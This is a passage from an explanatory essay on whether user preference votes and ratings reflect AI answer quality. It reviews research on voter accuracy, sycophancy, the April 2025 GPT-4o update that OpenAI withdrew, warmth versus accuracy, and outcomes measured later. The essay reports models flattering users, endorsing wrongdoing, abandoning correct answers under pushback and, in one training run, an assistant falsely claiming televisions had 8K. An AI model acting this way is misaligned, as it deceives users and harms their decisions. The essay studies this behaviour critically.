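If neither the voters nor Surge's reviewers could call a tie, random choices would disagree half the time, so Surge's figure would mean that voters did no better than chance by its reviewers' standard. Other comparisons found much more agreement. Users agreed with the experts in most cases in *Chatbot Arena*, and in 68% of a sample of 100 votes that Miroyan and colleagues checked, leaving out ties. Surge may have reviewed votes between more closely matched answers or applied a stricter standard of accuracy. Its figure is too far from the others to represent votes in general.

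Arena has a commercial interest too. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In its factuality post, which was not a reply to Surge, Arena concedes that people find factuality hard to judge and that votes may not always reflect it. Arena does not think that rewarding style is a mistake in itself, because good communication is part of a good answer, but it worries that an attractive answer can hide errors. It adds that people would seldom prefer a short answer that is entirely true to a much more informative one that is 90% true, unless the stakes were very high.

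Surge is right that many voters don't check facts, and the automated checking would be unnecessary if votes alone were enough. But Surge goes too far in treating the votes as worthless. Voters agree with careful experts about 70% of the time, so their votes provide real information, even if it is not mainly about accuracy.

### Do the mistakes average out?

A few careless votes do not matter on a leaderboard with millions of votes if the mistakes are random. Suppose careful voters would choose model A over model B 60% of the time, but half of all voters click at random. A's win rate falls to 55%, and its lead on the Elo-like scale shrinks from 70 points to 35. With enough votes, A will still rank above B.

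The reply fails if most voters make the same mistake in favour of the same model. More votes then only make the wrong result look more certain, as with the frightened patients who choose reassurance.

A mistake that voters share doesn't always distort a ranking. If voters all lean towards the answer on the left, the effect cancels out as long as each model appears on the left half the time. The effect of a confident tone doesn't cancel out, because the tone stays with the model from battle to battle. If one model sounds surer than another when it is wrong, voters who trust confidence will consistently favour it.

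The evidence suggests that judges share many of their mistakes about accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the training, depending on the task, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers also tended to err in one direction, and collecting more votes would not correct either problem.

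Arena (2026) has tried out a Fact Checker that shows how likely each claim in an answer is to be true, but in February it worked only in chats with a single model, not in battles. Arena could offer it to a random half of voters in battles before they choose. If accurate answers won more often in that half, the difference would show how much voters care about accuracy that they cannot see for themselves. If accurate answers won equally often in both halves, voters would have either ignored the tool or knowingly preferred less accurate answers.

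## Agreement and flattery

If an assistant tells a tenant that she was right to shout at her landlord, she may well prefer that answer because it takes her side. A fact checker can catch a wrong date, but it has little to check in an answer like this.

### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or good advice support. Suppose the tenant phoned her landlord about the boiler, shouted at him and hung up, and now asks an assistant whether she overreacted. It could reply in several ways:

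| Reply | Tone | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| "Good for you! He needed to hear that." | Warm | Yes |
| "Your response was proportionate to his neglect." | Neutral | Yes |
| "A week without heating is miserable. I'd still apologise for shouting, because you need him to send an engineer." | Warm | No |
| "Apologise. You need him to send an engineer." | Curt | No |

An assistant can be warm and polite while telling a tenant that she was wrong to shout at her landlord. Agreement can also be justified. If she correctly says that the landlord has to repair the boiler, the assistant should agree. Calling a reply sycophantic therefore depends on a view of what good advice would be. Someone who thinks the landlord deserved the shouting would not call a reply defending it sycophantic.

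In ordinary use, "sycophancy" also implies a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to ancient Greek and to the idea of calculated insincerity for personal gain. An assistant can meet the definition above without such a motive. The paper also criticises researchers for measuring sycophancy in models' answers without studying how people perceive it.

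Agreement on facts is easier to measure than approval of what a user has done, because facts can be checked against an answer key. If a user says that Nice is the capital of France, the key shows that the assistant should disagree. Approval can also accompany disagreement. If someone says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, it both contradicts and validates them. Praise can be excessive in either setting. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of models' excessive praise is for users' work and ideas, so an assistant can flatter someone without changing its position on anything.

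### What an early study found in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave in easily when users questioned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when asked "Are you sure?"

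To test whether people's choices had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then estimated each feature's weight in people's choices, much as style control does. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

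Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the features most predictive of winning, although not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but an effect of that size could change a model's ranking. A model that won 56% of otherwise even battles would gain about 42 points on an Elo-like scale, and only 20 points separated the top five models on Arena in November 2026.

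The analysis has the same weakness as style control. Users are often right, so an answer that matches their views is often better. The fitted model can adjust for this only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answers were true.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one answer agreed persuasively while another corrected the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

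These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions. Their mistakes show that a persuasive falsehood can fool an outsider, as can the confident wording discussed in the previous section, but not how much people enjoy being agreed with.

Optimising for preference judgements had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of several answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. But some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so preference judgements were probably one cause among several.

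### Eleven models and a human comparison

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied approval of users' conduct, which they call *social sycophancy*. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. An LLM judge recorded whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The *endorsement rate* is the share of approving replies among those that took a clear position:

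| Prompts | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

One of the dishonest acts was putting a former supervisor's signature on a new piece of work.

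Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the gaps in the first two rows, 48 and 51 points, average close to that.

Two features of the method make the gap look larger than it would to an ordinary user. The researchers chose Reddit posts that the community had condemned, so the human rate of 0% reflects a collective verdict, and individual readers must sometimes have sided with the writer. Many replies also took no clear side, and for the median model only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted towards the rate. Still, siding with the writer in half of the cases where most outsiders blame them is a strong tendency.

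### Three experiments with 2,405 people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with participants in the United States to test how such replies affect people. They *preregistered* all three, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

In two of the experiments, each participant imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, as the person the community had blamed. They read one reply, which either approved of that person's actions or did not. In one experiment, the reply's tone was also either warm or neutral. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply.

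In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version and the rest to a version that did not take their side. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy on their answers:

| Outcome | Tone experiment (804 people) | Source experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
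|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones.

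Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore compare approval with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from disapproving replies that made people feel guilty. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad advice, since outsiders had already judged them, but weaker evidence of how people behave in their own lives. All three experiments measured people's intentions shortly after the reply, not whether anyone made up with a friend.

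### Why people rate the harmful replies higher

A person in a dispute usually has only her own account of it, and she judges advice partly by whether it fits that account. If a tenant already thinks her landlord provoked her, a reply that agrees seems perceptive. Because the reply confirms her view of the quarrel, she rates it highly, but it also gives her no reason to apologise and so makes a reconciliation less likely.

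The wording of the replies supports this explanation. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might have changed the user's mind. This omission is hard to notice, and participants often called the sycophantic versions "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

Models also seldom tell users outright that they are right. Stanford (2026) describes, for example, a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called the deception "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. A reader could easily mistake such language for a balanced assessment.

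Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants rated only one kind of reply, and the honest one might have stood out if they had been able to compare several. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this by having 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

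A vote for the sycophantic AI is therefore reasonable evidence that the person felt understood, but poor evidence that the advice was good, even by that person's own judgement.

### Are strangers the right comparison?

In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agrees that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on users' preferences, but doubts that highly rated comments and expert replies represent ordinary human advice. Meng also points out, in a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that people flatter each other too. Reducing sycophancy could also make assistants seem less empathetic and harder to use.

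In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right human comparison depends on the assistant's role. An editor, a friend and a neutral adviser should not agree equally often, and people use one assistant as all three. Cheng and colleagues had compared models with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a neutral source. A second comparison, with crowdworkers, gave similar results. They accept that close friends might be either more or less approving than strangers. On empathy, they cite their tone experiment, in which a warm style did not account for the effects.

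Meng's objection weakens the claim that models approve of users more than people do, because a user's best friend might have approved just as often as the models did. It hardly affects the experiments, because they compared one AI reply with another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already seen users' approval diverge from good advice in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

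OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small invented example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering reply 3 points above the honest one. If the thumbs data have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply leads by:

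(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w

Training still favours the honest reply when the thumbs data has a weight of 20%. At 30% it favours the flattering one, although each reply's scores on the two signals are unchanged.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and a small A/B test, and the results of both looked good. The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These three measures all depend on what users like, so they could easily agree and still miss sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for it.

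Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in its tone and style, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive results from users. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

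OpenAI also changed its release rules. Behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' impressions. The company added tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial stage for some updates.

The episode shows that a model can pass an A/B test and still be bad enough for its developer to withdraw it within days. It does not prove that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem after the release.

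### The protests when GPT-4o was replaced

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, many of whom were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

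OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April update more than three months before users lost a different version in August, so their complaints don't necessarily show that they wanted the flattery back. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users were also angry at the software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each request. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman admitted that this software had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

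*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found a similar mixture in about 57,000 posts. Roughly 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many concerned OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company.

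On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Most ChatGPT users don't pay and could not select GPT-4o, so the percentage understates its appeal among those who could. Users protested again, and some tried to build their own copies, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

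These people had used GPT-4o for months, so their preference was better informed than a vote cast after reading two short answers, and harder to dismiss as a passing reaction to a compliment. But their attachment doesn't show that the model gave them good advice, and some may have valued it because it seldom disagreed with them.

### Do people reject flattery once they notice it?

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some said its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others approved, and a few compared its validation to a technique psychotherapists use. Only about 1.3% of the discussions reported a loss of trust, although people who never noticed the flattery would have had no reason to mention it.

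There is also evidence that people do not want ever more sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used an ordinary assistant, an objective version of it or one of two sycophantic versions, and rated it out of 5. The ordinary assistant had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. Extra sycophancy therefore did not raise either rating, but making the assistant objective lowered both. This may be partly because the ordinary assistant was already fairly sycophantic on benchmarks. The objective version may also have seemed cold, and people rated it much lower for respect than the most sycophantic version (3.66 against 4.47).

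People seem less drawn to agreement when an answer agrees with someone else. The participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, who judged answers to prompts that others had written, showed no clear preference for agreement. An Arena voter who asks about her own quarrel is, like Cheng and colleagues' participants, judging answers that may agree with her. Developers who check for sycophancy by asking contractors to compare answers to other people's prompts could miss much of its appeal.

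Researchers could test for a considered preference by showing participants both replies along with the other person's account of the dispute. If most still chose the approving reply, sycophancy would be closer to something people knowingly want, like the comfort the dying patient wanted.

### Does warmth cost accuracy?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

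The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by about 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between the two grew to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. A developer who ran only standard tests of knowledge and mathematics could have missed the problem, because scores on the two tests hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test.

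To check whether training itself made the models worse, the researchers trained three of them on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

This is good evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that warmth has to. In their tone experiment, Cheng and colleagues changed only the tone of the replies, not the verdict, so a warm reply could still tell someone they were wrong. Training a model to be warm doesn't guarantee that its verdicts stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, so a model that learns warm language from human writing may learn the softening too. Ibrahim told PsyPost, in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, that the lesson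 is not "warmth is bad". Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though nobody yet knows how well that would work.

The protesters who missed GPT-4o's warmth were not necessarily asking for bad advice, and a developer could in principle give them the warmth without the bad advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) disputes that GPT-4o's successors lost its empathy.

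### Recent models

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, but the problem persists. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected. Every version with further training dropped its answer at least sometimes. Some of these versions had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, so preference judgements cannot be the only cause.

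Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly a model held its answer before the user objected. When the user named an alternative, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A good adviser would give up a guess more readily than a well-established answer. A user who objects to one of these models and gets an apology therefore learns very little about whether she was right.

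## Judgements made now and benefits that come later

When an AI assistant tells a tenant that she was right to shout at her landlord, she can rate the advice as soon as she reads it. She finds out how good it was when she next needs the landlord to send an engineer, but by then nobody asks her to rate it again.

An *immediate judgement* is one that a person makes on reading an answer, and a *delayed judgement* is one she makes after living with the result. Benefit is distinct from both, since an answer can leave her better or worse off without her noticing. For a joke or a bedtime story, all three hardly differ, because enjoyment is the whole purpose. They can diverge when the answer is a means to something else, such as passing an exam, finishing a job or ending a quarrel.

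### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of social media with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

Their user has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive, and "system 2" thinks ahead. The user looks at one item after another, and each item has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case she goes on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. If the item doesn't hook her, system 2 decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever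 else she could be doing. If system 2 chooses to visit at all, the averages are:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she sees while system 2 is still interested. The second covers the items after that, when impulse alone keeps her there. If the net value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. Here are some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1:

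| Version of the feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interests her for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 4/5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

In an A/B test, viewing would rise from 5 items to 9 in both the second and third versions, although one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other removes most of it. If the company kept raising p, viewing would climb until the user suddenly quit. The company in this model wants only to please its users, but it fails because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want.

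Moreish content may also be better content. If v rises with moreishness, say as 2 + 0.8p, then at a p of 0.5 she views 6 items and gets a net value of 6, which is more than she gets from the original feed. At a p of 0.8 she views 9 items, but the net value is only 4.2. The number of items she views is then a good guide to value only up to a point.

The model describes scrolling, which is less deliberate than a blind vote between two answers, so it applies more directly to measures such as how long people chat or whether they come back. Since system 2 decides whether to visit, a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But it shows only that the user expects some net value, and she would return to the feed worth 1 as well as the feed worth 9. Experiments are needed to find out how often real users are in this position.

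### Practice scores and exam scores

A pupil can finish an exercise without learning anything from it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024, published in PNAS in 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

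Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which used GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with guidance from teachers and instructions to withhold answers. The 2024 version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. If pupils without AI averaged 40 points out of 100 in both practice and the exam (an invented figure), the GPT Base group would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam.

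Pupils who practised with GPT Tutor scored higher than those who used GPT Base, both in practice and on the exam. But the practice scores didn't show that the GPT Base pupils would have done better on the exam if they had practised without an assistant. Votes between two assistants can't show this either, because having no assistant is never one of the options. The published figures are for scores, so they don't show which assistant the pupils would have voted for.

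Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worried about students using such tools "as a crutch". Later studies suggest that the risk depends on how students use the tools. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. Of the 1,686 papers in its collection, only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. AI looked more promising when students used it to understand material than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently.

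The review also found that students often enjoy learning with AI more without learning more. In one of its studies, 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. Those with the chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective, but the two groups' learning gains did not differ significantly. In another, 199 American college students got feedback that either gave the answer at once or began with encouragement and hints. The encouragement and hints made them feel more encouraged and independent, but the immediate answers led to higher test scores. Withholding answers was therefore the worse method here, unlike in Bastani and colleagues' study.

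Students' ratings can also match how much they learn. American high school students who used an interactive AI textbook liked it better than an ordinary digital one and scored higher, both immediately and several days later. But because the two do not always match, an immediate rating is weak evidence about learning and can overstate or understate it. Most tests in these studies came within about a week, so Walker and colleagues could not say whether any gains last.

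### Programmers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that tested how well adults judge their own work. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

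The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119, and the programmer believed it had taken 80.

These tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. METR began a second experiment in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that programmers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more), and that new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The true gain may be larger, because the experiment missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

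The finding that still matters is the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured. They were experts, and their estimates were wrong even though they gave them after finishing the work. A programmer who has done a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken her without it.

People still rely on such impressions. In a survey about AI at work that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR suspects its staff had the earlier gap in mind.

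### Conversations that people liked and sometimes regretted

Personal advice is harder to score than code or mathematics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of harm in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It counts a person as *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

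Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI creates that potential when it confirms a user's belief in a government plot, or when it writes every message a user sends to his girlfriend. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

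Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values or taken on a moral judgement that was not theirs. Some immediately regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief.

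The low ratings are less informative than they look, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify those conversations. Someone who says "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The high ratings are also limited, because users rated whole conversations without seeing an alternative answer, and only some users rate at all. Claude's ratings were usually within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn "mild" into "moderate", and the comparison depends on telling those two levels apart.

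The danger for training may also be smaller than the thumbs data suggest. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. Its picks were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random, so it neither favoured such answers, as users seemed to, nor selected against them.

### Rating an answer after the outcome

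In ordinary preference training, a rater reads a conversation and has to guess how things will turn out. An assistant can improve its rating by making that guess too hopeful. One response is to collect the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes a way to do this without waiting, by showing the rater a simulated outcome first.

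For example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's assistant about three models and decides whether to buy one. A simulator then reports whether the television she chose has 8K. Only after this report does the rater compare the conversation with another and choose the better one. The rest of the training stays the same. The assistant's sales talk is not an input to the simulator, so a false claim about the resolution cannot improve the simulated outcome.

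In the training runs, a language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. One assistant trained this way said that two of the televisions had 8K when none did. When the assistant was trained with simulated hindsight, both ratings and benefit rose.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. Each person had a set requirement, rated the assistant after deciding, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Benefit was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

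| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were practically tied on the first rating, so a ranking based on it would have missed a large difference between them. This is the clearest evidence that immediate approval can hide harm, because the same people gave both ratings and only the information available to them changed.

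The television example is also an easy case, because a simulator can look up whether the television has 8K, and that settles the matter within minutes. For the tenant's letter, a simulator would have to predict how the landlord would respond. It might predict this badly, and the assistant would then learn to write letters that suit the simulated landlord rather than the real one. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

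### The costs of waiting

Measuring real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes, but it takes time, and companies release new models every few weeks. A school that followed its pupils for a year would get results about an assistant that had since been replaced. Many people also drop out of long studies, and those who remain may be the satisfied ones.

A later outcome also has many causes. The tenant's boiler may stay broken because the landlord is on holiday, even if her letter was good. Suppose one assistant's letters get 53% of boilers repaired within a week and another's get 50%. A researcher would need about 4,300 tenants per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting that 60% of readers prefer one of the letters would take about 200 votes.

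Random assignment, as in the school and programming experiments, solves part of the problem because it can show whether one assistant leads to better results than another, or than no assistant. But it cannot show which of the hundreds of answers a pupil received helped, and developers need that information to train on outcomes.

Judging single answers by their outcomes can also reward bad advice. Suppose that 97 out of 100 people with a seven-week cough have nothing serious. If an assistant tells all 100 that the cough will pass, 97 will later say that it was right and saved them a trip to the hospital. A vote taken later would go heavily against the advice to have an X-ray, although three people badly needed one. Developers would have to weigh how much each outcome mattered instead of counting satisfied users. Liang and colleagues' measure of benefit does this in a simple way.

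### Who may say that a satisfied user was badly served?

A defender of votes can call this condescending. A pupil who wants to be finished by six o'clock has got what he asked for, and so has a programmer who finds her work more pleasant with AI. A researcher who says they were badly served may be substituting her own aims for theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make such a choice when they treat the wishes of system 2 as the person's actual preferences. Their equations don't require this, and someone who thinks impulses should count too could use the same equations and reach a different verdict.

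Sharma and colleagues try to avoid imposing values by letting each person discover her own. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself. For example, they don't think people who navigate by GPS are worse off for having forgotten how to steer by the stars. They also accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But they still needed a way to decide when a user had deferred too much, and for that they used a model made by the company whose product they were studying.

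The objection hardly applies to the shoppers, who had stated a requirement and lowered their own ratings when they learned that their purchase didn't meet it. The programmers made a factual error about how long their work took, and METR can point that out without telling them how to work. A programmer could know that AI slowed her down and still want it because it made the work easier.

The school set the standard for the pupils. A school is entitled to decide that its pupils should learn mathematics, but their exam results would not show that ChatGPT had badly served an adult who only wanted a sum done.

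The users who adopted false beliefs are the hardest case, because most of them never complained. The argument that the AI served them badly depends on the beliefs being false, and someone reading a single transcript may not be able to establish that. If the beliefs can be shown to be false, the users' satisfaction is a poor defence of the advice, because it rests on those same beliefs. If the facts are uncertain and a fully informed user still stands by her choice, a critic's remaining objection is mostly a disagreement about how she should live.

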